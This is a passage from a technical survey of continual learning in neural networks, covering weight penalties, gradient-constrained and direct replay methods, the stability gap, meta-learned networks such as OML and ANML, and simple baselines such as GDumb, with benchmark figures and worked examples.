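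Weight penalties remain attractive when old data cannot be kept. The review *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring* recommends them for devices with little memory because they need no stored examples. It also warns that they fail as tasks become less compatible and need careful tuning to avoid both forgetting and rigidity. EWC showed this rigidity on Continual World, where it learned new tasks slowly.

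## Gradient Episodic Memory and the replay of stored examples

EWC protects old tasks without keeping their data, while replay reuses some of that data or a substitute for it. Anthony Robins described two forms of replay in *Catastrophic Forgetting, Rehearsal and Pseudorehearsal* (1995). In rehearsal, the network trains on some old examples along with the new ones. Pseudorehearsal needs no old examples. Before training on new material, the program feeds random inputs into the network and records the outputs. It then trains the network on these input-output pairs together with the new material, which roughly preserves the network's old behavior.

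### Old examples as a constraint

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced along with the accuracy matrix, stores the last few examples of each task in a buffer. It uses them to check whether each training step would harm performance on an old task, rather than training on them directly.

GEM computes the gradient g_k of each old task's loss from that task's stored examples. It accepts a step with gradient g if

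g · g_k ≥ 0 for every earlier task k

A negative product means that the step would raise the loss on that task. GEM then replaces g with the closest vector g̃ that satisfies all the constraints. This vector always has the form

g̃ = g + Σ v_k g_k, with every v_k ≥ 0

so the program has to find only one number for each old task, not one for each weight. The constraints stop old losses from rising but let them fall, so later learning can still improve earlier tasks. They hold only approximately, because they assume small steps and stored examples that represent the whole task.

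On the 20 rotated-digit tasks, GEM reached an average accuracy of 0.86 after one pass through the data, with a backward transfer of +0.05. EWC reached 0.55. GEM also beat a network trained on the same data in shuffled order (0.83), probably because that network saw each example only once, while GEM reused the examples in its buffer. On CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks with a separate output layer for each, GEM's accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 stored images to 65.4% with 5,120.

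GEM is slow because it computes a gradient for every old task at every step. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced the separate constraints with a single one. A-GEM draws a random batch of stored examples from all the old tasks and computes one reference gradient, g_ref. If g · g_ref is negative, it uses

g̃ = g − [(g · g_ref) / (g_ref · g_ref)] g_ref

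This removes the part of g that points against g_ref. Suppose g = (1, −1) and g_ref = (0, 1). Their dot product is −1, so the original step would raise the old loss by about η, the step size. The formula gives (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0), which leaves the old loss unchanged. However, the model learns the new task more slowly, since that task's loss now falls by about η instead of 2η.

A-GEM tries to keep the average loss over old tasks from rising, but the loss on an individual task can still rise. Suppose g is the same as before and two old tasks have gradients (0, 1) and (0, −3). The average gradient is (0, −1), and its dot product with g is positive, so A-GEM accepts the step. The first task's loss rises by η while the second's falls by 3η. GEM would reject the step and use (1, 0) instead.

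The two methods had similar accuracy. A-GEM scored 89.1% on shuffled digits and 62.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 89.5% and 61.2% for GEM. The A-GEM paper puts the speedup at about 100 times, but its training times show a smaller one. On the digits, GEM took 3,442 seconds and A-GEM took 477, so A-GEM was about 7 times faster. On CIFAR-100, GEM took 5,238 seconds and A-GEM took 449, a speedup of about 12 times.

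### Training on the stored examples directly

The obvious alternative is to add the stored examples to the training data. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato dismissed this because they expected the network to overfit: it would memorize the few stored examples and do badly on the rest of the old task. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this happens.

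Their version of experience replay combines ten new examples with ten random ones from the buffer at each step and follows the average of the gradients from the two sets. The table compares this with A-GEM for three invented gradients, all with g_ref = (0, 1).

| New task's gradient | A-GEM's gradient | Replay's gradient | Old loss with A-GEM | Old loss with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | unchanged | unchanged |
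| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | unchanged | falls by 0.5η |
| (1, −3) | (1, 0) | (0.5, −1) | unchanged | rises by η |

Replay doesn't guarantee that the loss on an old task won't rise. But with replay the model keeps learning from the old examples even when they don't conflict with the new task, whereas A-GEM uses them only to correct harmful steps.

The experiments used shuffled digits, CIFAR-100, miniImageNet (photographs in 100 classes) and CUB (photographs of 200 kinds of bird). The researchers chose each method's settings on three tasks, then ran it once through the remaining tasks, 17 for each set of photographs. The network received the task label. The table gives average accuracy on the photographs for the smallest and largest buffers. The largest held 13 images per class, or 10 for birds. "Balanced" replay reserves equal space for every class, and "random" replay keeps a random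 sample of everything seen so far.

| Method | Stored images per class | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0 | 40.6% | 34.7% | 55.7% |
| EWC | 0 | 41.2% | 37.7% | 55.0% |
| A-GEM | 1 | 54.9% | 48.2% | 62.1% |
| Balanced replay | 1 | 56.2% | 49.0% | 65.0% |
| Random replay | 1 | 53.1% | 44.4% | 61.7% |
| A-GEM | 10 or 13 | 63.1% | 54.0% | 62.5% |
| Random replay | 10 or 13 | 68.5% | 61.3% | 76.5% |
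| Joint training, one pass | all | 68.3% | 62.4% | 65.6% |

Storing one image per class raised accuracy by 9 to 16 points over sequential fine-tuning. With 13 images per class, or 2.6% of the CIFAR-100 training data, random replay matched joint training. Joint training is a weak upper reference here because it used each image only once. That probably also explains why replay beat it by 11 points on the bird images.

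Replay was also fast. Training on CIFAR-100 took 116 seconds with balanced replay, compared with 87 for fine-tuning and 230 for A-GEM. The single pass over the data put EWC at a disadvantage, since the A-GEM paper had found that EWC needs several passes and a large network to work well.

### Why a few examples were enough

To find out why replay did not overfit, Chaudhry and colleagues trained a network on one set of rotated digits and then on another, storing one image of each digit from the first set. After training on the first set, the network was 85% accurate on it. When they continued training on the ten stored images alone, the network memorized them and its accuracy on the rest of that set fell to 40%, which is the overfitting that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had warned about.

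With the second task's data added, the network still fitted the ten stored images almost perfectly, but its weights also had to work for many other digits. Where the two rotations were similar, features that suited the new digits also suited the old ones, which limited the overfitting. Replay gave better accuracy on the first task than training on the second task's data alone, whatever the angle between the two rotations.

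This protection depends on the tasks having something in common. When the rotations differ greatly, an upside-down 2 can look like a 5, and the two tasks require conflicting answers. Accuracy on the first task was 30% after training on both the new data and the stored images, compared with 40% after training on the stored images alone. Most continual learning benchmarks split one dataset into parts or transform the same images, so good results with tiny buffers may not carry over to tasks with less in common.

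### Which examples to keep

The random sample in these experiments comes from reservoir sampling, a method for drawing a fair sample from a stream of unknown length. The first M examples fill a buffer with M places. After that, the nth example enters the buffer with probability M/n and replaces a randomly chosen stored example. Every example seen so far then has the same chance, M/n, of being in the buffer. If each earlier example was in the buffer with probability M/(n−1) before the nth arrived, and a stored example stays with probability 1 − (M/n)(1/M) = (n−1)/n, then multiplying the two probabilities gives M/n.

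Reservoir sampling works without information about where one task ends and the next begins, but with a small buffer it can leave some classes with no stored examples. In the CIFAR-100 test with one image per class, the buffer had 85 places for 85 classes. The chance that a random sample of this size misses a given class is about (84/85)^85, or 37%, so about 31 classes would have no stored image by the end. This explains why balanced replay did better with the smallest buffers and reservoir sampling did better with larger ones. Chaudhry and colleagues also tried starting with reservoir sampling and switching to a balanced buffer once any class was down to its last image. This combination did at least about as well as the better of the two methods at each stage.

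*iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) chooses the stored images more deliberately. The method is designed for the class-incremental setting and divides a fixed budget of images equally among all the classes seen so far. For each new class, it averages the features that the network extracts from all the class's training images. It then picks images one at a time, each time taking the one that brings the average features of the chosen images closest to that class average. The earliest picks are therefore the most useful, so when new classes need space, iCaRL drops the last images picked for each class.

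iCaRL also uses the stored images to classify new ones. It averages the features of each class's stored images and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. An ordinary output layer has separate weights for each class, which go out of date when training changes the features. iCaRL avoids this problem by recomputing the averages with the current network.

Finally, iCaRL trains on the new classes and stored images together, with a loss that also penalizes the network for departing from its earlier output scores for the old classes. Learning without Forgetting uses the same kind of term, called distillation. The table shows how removing these parts affects accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 2,000 stored images. The accuracies are averaged over all stages of training, so they are higher than the final accuracies.

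| Version | 2 classes at a time | 10 classes | 50 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full iCaRL | 57.0% | 64.1% | 68.6% |
| Ordinary output layer instead of nearest average | 36.6% | 59.3% | 68.2% |
| No distillation | 57.6% | 59.9% | 65.3% |
| Replay only, with neither | 57.0% | 58.1% | 61.5% |
| Distillation only, with no stored images | 11.7% | 44.4% | 64.5% |

Stored images account for most of iCaRL's advantage when classes arrive in small groups. With two classes at a time, plain replay did as well as the full method, and adding distillation without the nearest-average rule cut accuracy by 20 points. The other parts of the method helped more with larger groups and fewer updates. Averages of the carefully chosen images worked almost as well as averages over a class's complete training data, which would have raised accuracy by only 0.4 points with ten classes at a time.

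### Storing outputs or generating inputs

iCaRL records the old network's outputs each time new classes arrive, so it needs clear boundaries between groups. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, wanted a method for streams that change gradually. Dark Experience Replay stores each example with the raw output scores that the network gave it at the time. Later training adds a penalty for moving away from those scores:

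L = loss on new examples + α × average of ‖stored scores − current scores‖²

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Scores hold more information than a label because they also show how highly the network rated each wrong answer. An image of a 7 might have a fairly high score for "1" and a very low one for "8". The stored scores come from many moments in training, so the method never needs to save a copy of the whole network at a task boundary. Buzzega and colleagues report that it outperformed established methods on standard benchmarks and on a new stream of digits without sharp task boundaries. However, the penalty also preserves the network's mistakes on any example it had not yet learned well when the program stored the scores.

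Generative replay returns to Robins's idea of making up the old inputs, but with a network that learns to produce realistic ones. Random pixels look nothing like photographs, so the outputs they produce carry little information about how a network handles real images. In *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017), the learner consists of a generator, which produces imitations of past data, and a solver, which does the actual task. For each new task, the method takes three steps:

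1. The old generator produces imitations of earlier data, and the old solver labels them.
2. A new generator trains on a mixture of these imitations and the real data for the new task.
3. A new solver trains on the same mixture, using the old solver's labels for the imitations.

Errors can build up because each generator learns about old tasks only from the previous generator. When the learner reaches its tenth task, its images of the first task come from the ninth generator. If each generator spoiled 2% of the images that were still good, and none ever recovered, about 17% would be bad by then. Wrong labels from the old solver add to the problem. *Marginal Replay vs Conditional Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) compares this design with generators that produce images of a requested class, which don't need to be labeled afterward. It also points out that if the learner generates a fixed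 number of images for each new task, to keep training time constant, each old task gets a smaller share as tasks accumulate, and some forgetting follows.

Generative replay did well on the digit tests in the last section, but digits are easy to generate. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* extends the method to harder images by generating the network's internal features instead of pixels.

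### When the old data cannot be kept

Storage seldom rules out replay for small images. The 2,000 images in iCaRL's CIFAR-100 buffer take up about 6 MB uncompressed, and Rebuffi and colleagues note that many thousands of compressed images fit in the space a typical deep network takes up. Storage is a more serious limit on small devices. It is also more serious when the number of classes grows indefinitely, because every class needs at least one stored image.

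Privacy is a stricter limit. If a hospital has to delete patients' scans after a certain time, it can't keep even one per class, which rules out GEM, A-GEM, iCaRL and Dark Experience Replay. *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* proposes using generated data in such cases. But generators sometimes reproduce their training examples closely, so deleting the originals doesn't guarantee the personal information is gone. Weight penalties and frozen networks are safer because they store no examples.

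### The stability gap

All the results above come from tests at the end of a task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every training step and found that accuracy on old tasks drops sharply just after a new task begins, then largely or partly recovers. They named this the stability gap.

In one experiment, a network with experience replay learned miniImageNet as 20 tasks without task labels and reached a final average accuracy of 32.9%. The researchers also recorded its lowest accuracy on each earlier task at any step after it had learned that task. These lows averaged 0.5%, no better than guessing among 100 classes, but by the end of training, average accuracy on the same tasks had recovered to about 31%. When the researchers tested only once every 1,000 steps, the lows averaged 3.6%, so infrequent testing understates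 the drop.

The gap grows as tasks become less alike. In a test with three sets of rotated digits and 1,000 stored examples, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered the final average accuracy by 6.6 points. The average low point fell much further, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by comparing the gradients from the new and the stored examples. When a new task begins, the network already fits the stored examples well, so their gradient is close to zero and the first steps follow the new task almost entirely. As the weights move, the loss on the stored examples rises, and their gradient grows until the updates bring that loss back down. On this account, replay works partly by letting the network forget and then teaching it again.

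The same reasoning applies to EWC, whose penalty has no slope at the old weights, and to Learning without Forgetting, whose old and new outputs are identical before the first step. Both showed the gap, even when the network received task labels. GEM had a larger gap than plain replay in the experiments on pairs of digits, although it should be an exception because its constraints depend on the angle between gradients and not on their size. De Lange and colleagues observed that GEM's corrections shrank to almost nothing for a few steps after some task switches, but they left the full explanation open.

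A larger buffer doesn't remove the cause of the drop. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, found that the drop occurs even when the learner trains on the true joint loss over all tasks. The problem therefore lies in the path training takes as well as in the loss it minimizes. They tried to improve the path by combining replay with projections like GEM's, but found no clear and consistent benefit.

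Another remedy targets the competition between new and old classes. In *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2022) compute the loss for new examples over only the classes in the current batch, and the loss for stored examples over every class seen so far. New examples therefore no longer push down the scores of old classes, which causes much of the damage at a task switch. This helps only when new classes compete with old ones, but the gap also appears with rotated digits, where every task has the same ten classes.

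The gap matters most for a system that people use while it learns. A network that scores well at every task boundary could still be almost useless for a short time after each one. De Lange and colleagues also warn that someone who controls the data stream could cause such drops on purpose by suddenly changing the data.

### Timing replay in language models

Most replay methods use old examples at every step or at fixed intervals. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a schedule for language models that depends on how far the weights have moved. The schedule is modeled on spaced repetition, in which people review new material after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 days, because human memory fades quickly at first and then more slowly.

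FOREVER keeps 2% of each old task's data and trains LoRA adapters. At each step it adds the size of the weight change, ‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖, to a running total for the current task. The total after the first 24 steps is the length of one "day", and replay takes place when the total reaches 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 days. During replay, a penalty also pulls the weights toward their values at the end of the previous task, more strongly when recent changes have been large.

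The method uses weight change as a proxy for forgetting, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that testing the model directly on old tasks might give a better schedule.

On three collections of language tasks, a small model with 0.6 billion weights averaged 61.5% with FOREVER. Replay at fixed intervals averaged 54.8%, and the best earlier method, VBM, averaged 60.3%. Joint training reached 67.8%. In self-synthesized rehearsal, the language model writes its own practice examples, much like generative replay. This method averaged 58.7%, so generated examples can be competitive when the model is already good at producing text.

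Feng and colleagues also compared different schedules on one sequence of 15 tasks.

| Replay schedule | Final score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and so on | 42.5% | −2.8 |
| Days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | 42.3% | −2.6 |
| Days 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and so on | 40.9% | −3.6 |
| The human intervals in reverse order | 37.2% | −7.8 |
| The human schedule, counted in training steps | 41.3% | −3.9 |
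| Only at the end of each task | 40.9% | −6.9 |

Replaying examples early and then at growing intervals clearly helped, but there is little sign that the human intervals are special, since simply doubling the interval worked about as well and led to slightly less forgetting. Counting weight change instead of steps added a modest 1.2 points, and the two measures differ little in practice. The replay for day 7 came between about steps 140 and 180, depending on the task, and would have come at step 168 if all updates were the same size.

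These scores come from tests at the end of each task, so they don't show whether FOREVER reduces the stability gap. FOREVER's first replay comes only after 24 steps, and De Lange and colleagues saw the sharpest drops right after the switch to a new task.

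## Online-aware meta-learning and networks trained to resist forgetting

Penalties and replay are applied while a network learns from a stream of data, whereas meta-learning mostly prepares the network beforehand, so that plain gradient descent on a later stream causes little forgetting. Thrun had also used earlier tasks to make a new one easier to learn, but did not test for forgetting.

Meta-learning runs two nested loops. In the inner loop, a copy of the network learns a short stream. The outer loop tests the copy on old and new material, discards it, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next copy does better. The outer loop can also adjust other things, such as the update rule, according to the survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020). Researchers call this process meta-training. In meta-testing, the outer loop is off and the network learns a new stream, usually made of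 classes that did not appear in meta-training.

A training step on new material raises the loss on old material when their gradients point in opposing directions. The outer loop can therefore reduce forgetting by finding starting weights at which the gradients agree. This requires differentiating through the inner steps, which involves second derivatives and makes long inner loops computationally demanding.

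### How OML prepares a network

Javed and White (2019), in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*, introduced online-aware meta-learning (OML). They divided the network into representation layers, which turn an input into features, and prediction layers, which turn the features into an answer. For images, these were six convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Each round of meta-training has four steps:

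1. Draw a stream of examples from the meta-training data, ordered by task.
2. Hold the representation layers fixed and update a copy of the prediction layers on one example at a time.
3. Measure the copy's loss on examples from the whole problem, and not only the latest task. The loss is high if the copy has failed to learn the new material or has lost the old.
4. Follow the gradient of this loss back through the inner steps, and use it to change the representation layers and the starting weights of the prediction layers.

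After meta-training, the representation layers stay fixed, and the prediction layers learn the new stream in a single pass of ordinary gradient descent. Fixing the representation turned out to be important. When Javed and White meta-learned only a starting point and let every layer change during the stream, the network did poorly.

They also trained a version whose inner loop used whole batches of data instead of one example at a time. The two versions did equally well on shuffled data, but OML did better on an ordered stream. Its advantage therefore came from less interference between examples, not from generally better features.

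### Why the features became sparse

OML's networks used an average of 3.8% of their feature units per image, compared with 38% for an ordinarily pretrained network, even though OML's outer loss doesn't directly reward sparsity. OML also had no dead units, which are units that never respond to any image. A method that explicitly encouraged sparse features used 4.9% of its units per image but left 14% of them dead.

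Sparse features reduce interference because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of the unit that feeds it, so a weight does not change when that unit is inactive. The feature layer had 2,304 units. If different images activated units independently of one another, two images would share about 333 active units when each activated 38% of the layer, but only about three when each activated 3.8%. In the sparser case, an update for one image would hardly change the next-layer weights that affect the output for the other.

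### Sine waves and handwritten characters

In one test, a network learned ten sine functions with random amplitudes and phases, one after another. It trained on 40 small batches from each function before moving to the next, and each input included the function's number. Meta-training used 400 functions, and testing used different ones. OML's average error hardly rose as it learned more functions, while a pretrained network had large errors on the functions it had learned first.

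The main test used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 images of each. Javed and White used 963 characters for meta-training and kept 660 for testing. All the networks first trained on the 963 characters. The table gives their accuracy after they then trained on 50 new characters, one at a time. Replay used a buffer of 200 images.

| Learning on the stream | Pretrained, all layers change | Pretrained, early layers fixed | OML |
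|---|---|---|---|
| Plain updates | 4.6% | 21.2% | 64.7% |
| EWC | 5.1% | 18.7% | 64.4% |
| Replay | 52.6% | 36.7% | 68.2% |
| Plain updates on shuffled data | 54.0% | 54.3% | 75.1% |

With plain updates and no stored images, OML beat every pretrained network in the table, including those that learned from shuffled data, so it must help a network learn from few examples as well as limit forgetting. Learning from an ordered stream instead of shuffled data still lowered its accuracy by about ten points. On a harder stream of 20 tasks with five characters each, plain updates reached 55.3% accuracy with OML and 11.8% with fixed pretrained layers.

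### ANML and the gating network

*Learning to Continually Learn* (Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea with ANML, which uses two networks. A prediction network computes features and classifies the image. A gating network takes the same image and outputs a gate between 0 and 1 for each feature, and ANML multiplies the feature by its gate. If a feature has the value 3 and its gate is 0.1, only 0.3 reaches the output layer, and the updates to the weights applied to this feature also shrink to a tenth. The gate therefore limits interference both when the network classifies an image and when it learns.

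Differentiating through a stream of hundreds of classes would be impractical, so ANML's inner loop covers just one character, with 20 images and 20 updates. The outer loss then measures the network's error on those 20 images and on 64 random images from all the meta-training characters. The random images stand in for everything the network should remember.

In meta-testing, ANML learned 600 new characters from 15 images each, using 9,000 updates that changed only the output layer. Afterward it classified 63.8% of unseen images correctly, compared with 71% when the same training images came in shuffled order. OML scored 18.2%, or 44.2% when only its last layer changed during the stream.

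The gate seems to have contributed little to this lead. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, note that OML matched ANML once Javed and White fixed a serious bug in their code. Later experiments also found that removing the gate did not reduce accuracy. ANML's results still suggest that sparsity only partly explains low forgetting, because ANML used more of its features per image than OML did (5.9% against 3.9%) but forgot less in the original comparison.

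### Rewarding gradients that agree

OML and ANML need a separate meta-training phase. Meta-Experience Replay (MER) runs its outer loop on the stream itself, with the help of a buffer. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, start from the dot product of the gradients for two examples. Here are two invented pairs, with a small step of size η on example 1:

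| Gradient for example 1 | Gradient for example 2 | Dot product | Effect on example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | loss falls by about 3η (transfer) |
| (2, 1) | (−1, 1) | −2 + 1 = −1 | loss rises by about η (interference) |

GEM corrects a step when such a product is negative. MER looks for weights at which the products are positive in the first place, in the hope that this will also hold for future examples. For two examples, its ideal objective is to minimize

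L₁ + L₂ − α (g₁ · g₂)

Here α is the step size. The direct calculation would need second derivatives, which MER avoids by using Reptile, a simpler meta-learning method. MER takes a series of steps on single examples, including the current example and some from the buffer, and then moves the weights only part of the way from where they started to where they ended.

A short calculation explains why single steps help. After a step on example 1, the gradient for example 2 is about g₂ − αH₂g₁, where H₂ is the matrix of second derivatives of its loss. Averaged over both possible orders, the two steps move the weights by

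−α(g₁ + g₂) + (α²/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂)

The expression in the last bracket is the gradient of g₁ · g₂, so the steps lower both losses and also increase the dot product. A single step on the average of the two gradients would not have this second effect.

MER helped most when the buffer was small. On 20 tasks of rotated digits with 5,120 stored images, its average accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 87.6% for GEM. With 200 images, the figures were 77.4% and 67.4%. Riemer and colleagues measured the dot products between new and past examples during training on these digits. The average was −1.65 with plain replay and +0.02 with MER, so MER removed most of the interference but produced very little transfer.

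MER's largest reported lead, over GEM on Omniglot, is less informative because GEM mostly failed to learn the characters in the first place. With each alphabet as a task, MER scored 75.2% and GEM 18.0%, but GEM's accuracy just after learning each alphabet was only 3.9%. On Javed and White's stream of 50 characters, MER beat plain replay by only 2.3 points when all layers could change (54.9% against 52.6%). With OML's fixed layers, MER reached 76.0%, the best result in that experiment, so the two kinds of meta-learning can work together. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a later method, La-MAML, which adjusts a separate learning rate for each weight.

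### Giving ordinary pretraining the same classes

OML and ANML are trained on 963 characters before the stream starts, and the test characters come from the same collection. This gives them an advantage over a method that starts from random weights, so both papers also tested networks with ordinary pretraining on the same characters. Those networks did very badly. In the ANML experiments, their accuracy after streams of 400 or more characters was below 3%, even on the images they had just trained on.

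In *Reset It and Forget It*, Frati, Traft and colleagues (2023) ran a better-matched comparison. They gave every method the same classes and the same small network without a gate, tuned each method's learning rates, and let only the last layer change during the stream. They also isolated a step that OML's inventors had considered inessential, resetting the output weights for the coming class to random values before each inner loop.

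The table compares three kinds of pretraining, with and without these resets. In alternating training, the network learns from single images of one class, then from a mixed batch, using ordinary gradients throughout. The streams contained either 600 new characters or 20 new classes of photographs from miniImageNet. Guessing among the 20 photograph classes would score 5%.

| Pretraining | Characters, no resets | Characters, resets | Photographs, no resets | Photographs, resets |
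|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffled training | 42.0% | 56.4% | 6.3% | 7.3% |
| Alternating training | 42.6% | 57.0% | 22.0% | 30.2% |
| Meta-learning | 42.2% | 67.6% | 21.0% | 23.3% |

Without resets, meta-learning on characters was no better than ordinary pretraining. Adding resets to ordinary pretraining closed more than half of the gap to the best result. A reset forces the earlier layers to produce features from which a fresh output layer can learn quickly, and the network starts each new stream with a fresh output layer.

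Frati and colleagues conclude that resets account for most of the benefit that earlier papers credited to meta-learning. That fits the results, but meta-learning with resets still led by more than ten points on characters. On photographs, alternating training, which takes less compute, was clearly better. Ordinary pretraining also reached 42.0% on a stream of 600 characters, so much of the reason for its very low scores in the ANML paper is probably how that paper set up the control, including letting two of its layers change during the stream.

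Another way to make the test fair is to remove the pretraining. *Meta Continual Learning via Dynamic Programming* (2020) gave OML and ANML no data for training a representation in advance, so they had to learn one as the tasks arrived. Javed and White had themselves called this an important next step.

### Streams that differ from meta-training

ANML's inner loop trained on one character at a time, yet the network could then learn 600 in a row. Another meta-learned model, OML, did much less well when the data changed. Irie and colleagues tested the public version, meta-trained on Omniglot, on MNIST digits split into five pairs. In the class-incremental setting it scored 24.9%, or 34.2% after they tuned the number of training steps, compared with about 20% for sequential fine-tuning. They suggest that the public model may be too closely tuned to the datasets its developers used.

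Their own method, Automated Continual Learning (ACL), also replaces gradient descent in the inner loop. A sequence model, which processes its inputs one after another, reads labeled images and changes its own weights as it goes. The core of the update is the delta rule:

W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

Here k is a key representing the current input, v is the value to store under it, and β is the step size. The model uses W itself to generate all three. For another key k′, the output changes by β(v − Wk)(k · k′), so storing a new value doesn't alter an old memory if their keys are at right angles. Meta-training on many streams has to find starting weights that generate suitable keys.

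At each task boundary, the outer loss adds up the errors on every task so far. When Irie and colleagues left out the errors on earlier tasks, the model forgot. After it read examples of five digits and then five classes of photographs, its accuracy on the digits was 43.7%, compared with 81.5% under the full loss. Learning from context can therefore cause forgetting too, even though gradient descent no longer runs during the stream.

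After further meta-training on streams of five Omniglot tasks, ACL scored 84.3% on the class-incremental digit test, compared with 19.8% for EWC. The comparison favors ACL, because EWC had no prior training on characters and the researchers used held-out MNIST images to choose which version of ACL to test. GeMCL, which was also meta-trained on Omniglot, scored 79.0%.

ACL's accuracy also depended heavily on the length of the stream. On Omniglot tasks with two possible answers each, it was 92.3% with five tasks, the number used in meta-training, but 82.0% with ten and 67.6% with 20. Extra data could lower accuracy too. A model meta-trained with five examples per class scored 74.6% on the digits when it received five per class, and 65.5% when it received 15.

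The learned rule also did not carry over well from characters to photographs. A version chosen for its performance on digits scored 55.8% on pairs of photograph classes from CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 50%. Adding a large pretrained vision model did not close the gap to other methods. With that model, ACL reached 68.3% on ten classes from CIFAR-100, while L2P, which trains prompts for a pretrained model, had scored 83.9% on all 100 classes.

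### Nested Learning and memories that update at different speeds

In most of this work, meta-training ends before the stream begins. *When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning* (2023) uses the term "continual meta-learning" for cases where the outer loop's own training problems arrive as a changing stream. Recent language model research has moved toward systems with several loops that run at different speeds, and some of these loops keep running while people use the system. Hou and colleagues discuss one example, test-time training, which can change a model's weights as it processes new inputs.

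*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats a model and its training procedure as one set of nested learning problems. The parts of a standard language model adapt at only two speeds, both extreme. Its attention layers respond to every new word in the context, while the weights that hold its long-term knowledge stop changing when training ends. Information in the context therefore never reaches long-term memory. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to a form of amnesia in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

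The Hope model combines a self-modifying module, which generates its own updates much as ACL does, with a "continuum memory system", a series of memory blocks that update at different rates. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they hold. Slower blocks keep information longer, so the model may recover from them part of what a fast block loses. Pretraining serves as the outer loop.

Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope on learning a new language, class-incremental learning, answering questions about new documents, and finding information in long texts. They report promising results and describe the models as proofs of concept. Updating a block more slowly delays forgetting in it but doesn't rule it out if the stream is long enough.

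*VisionHOPE* (2026) tried to adapt the design to image recognition. The self-modifying updates were unstable until the paper added a way to control their size. *VisionHOPE* kept only the self-modifying module and left out the multi-speed memory, because the memory would have needed an extra training objective to learn from while the model was in use.

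## GDumb and the blind classifier, two trivial learners that matched published methods

A new method can beat sequential fine-tuning and earlier methods on a benchmark that doesn't require continual learning. One way to test whether a benchmark requires it is to run a learner so simple that it should fail. Several such learners have matched or beaten published methods.

### How GDumb works

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020), in *GDumb*, combined a "greedy sampler" with a "dumb learner". While the stream runs, the sampler fills a buffer of k places and tries to give every class an equal share. It handles each new example in two steps:

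1. If the example's class is new, or has fewer stored examples than k divided by the number of classes so far, the sampler accepts the example. Otherwise it ignores it.
2. If the buffer is full, the sampler makes room by deleting a random example from the class that has the most.

With 12 places in memory and two classes, each class gets six. When a third class arrives, each class's share drops to four, so the first four examples of the new class replace two from each old class.

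GDumb does not train a network while the stream runs. Before each test, it trains a new, randomly initialized network on the buffer in shuffled order, as in ordinary machine learning. If the test supplies a task label, GDumb sets the probability of every class outside that task to zero.

GDumb's network can't forget earlier tasks because it never learns tasks in sequence. Its accuracy on old classes still falls as the stream goes on, because GDumb keeps fewer examples of each class and the network has to distinguish between more classes.

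### Where it won and where it lost

Prabhu and colleagues tested GDumb in setups that other papers had used for their own methods, keeping its training settings the same throughout. The table shows GDumb's final accuracy next to that of the best published method in each comparison. MIR is a form of replay that picks the stored examples on which the next update is most likely to worsen performance. BiC and iTAML also store old examples, while PackNet stores none.

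| Test | Stored images | GDumb | Best published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, class-incremental, one pass | 200 | 35.0% | 29.8% (MIR) |
| CIFAR-10, class-incremental, one pass | 500 | 45.8% | 40.0% (MIR) |
| CIFAR-10, class-incremental, one pass | 1,000 | 61.3% | 49.3% (MIR) |
| Digits, class-incremental, one pass | 500 | 91.9% | 87.6% (MIR) |
| Digits, class-incremental, many passes | 4,400 | 97.8% | 97.9% (iTAML) |
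| CIFAR-100, class-incremental, many passes | 2,000 | 24.1% | 46.9% (BiC) |
| Tiny ImageNet, task-incremental, many passes | 4,500 | 45.5% | 56.0% (PackNet) |
| Tiny ImageNet, task-incremental, many passes | 9,000 | 57.3% | 56.0% (PackNet) |
| CIFAR-100, task-incremental, one pass | 1,105 | 60.3% | 68.5% (replay) |

The CIFAR-10 results are the most damaging to the published methods. The dataset has 50,000 training images. GDumb trained a network on only 1,000 of them and beat methods that learned from the whole stream and also had a 1,000-image buffer. GEM scored 17.5% in the same test. GDumb also won, by 45.8% to 29.6%, when task boundaries were blurred and some classes were more common than others.

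GDumb had the advantage of training on its buffer many times, while its rivals trained on most images only once. In their supplement, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania varied the number of passes, using a different network. With 500 stored images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 28.4% after 8 passes, 39.9% after 64 and 47.5% after 512, so GDumb needed more than 64 passes to overtake MIR's 40.0%. But 64 passes over 500 images is 32,000 training examples, fewer than in a single pass over the stream.

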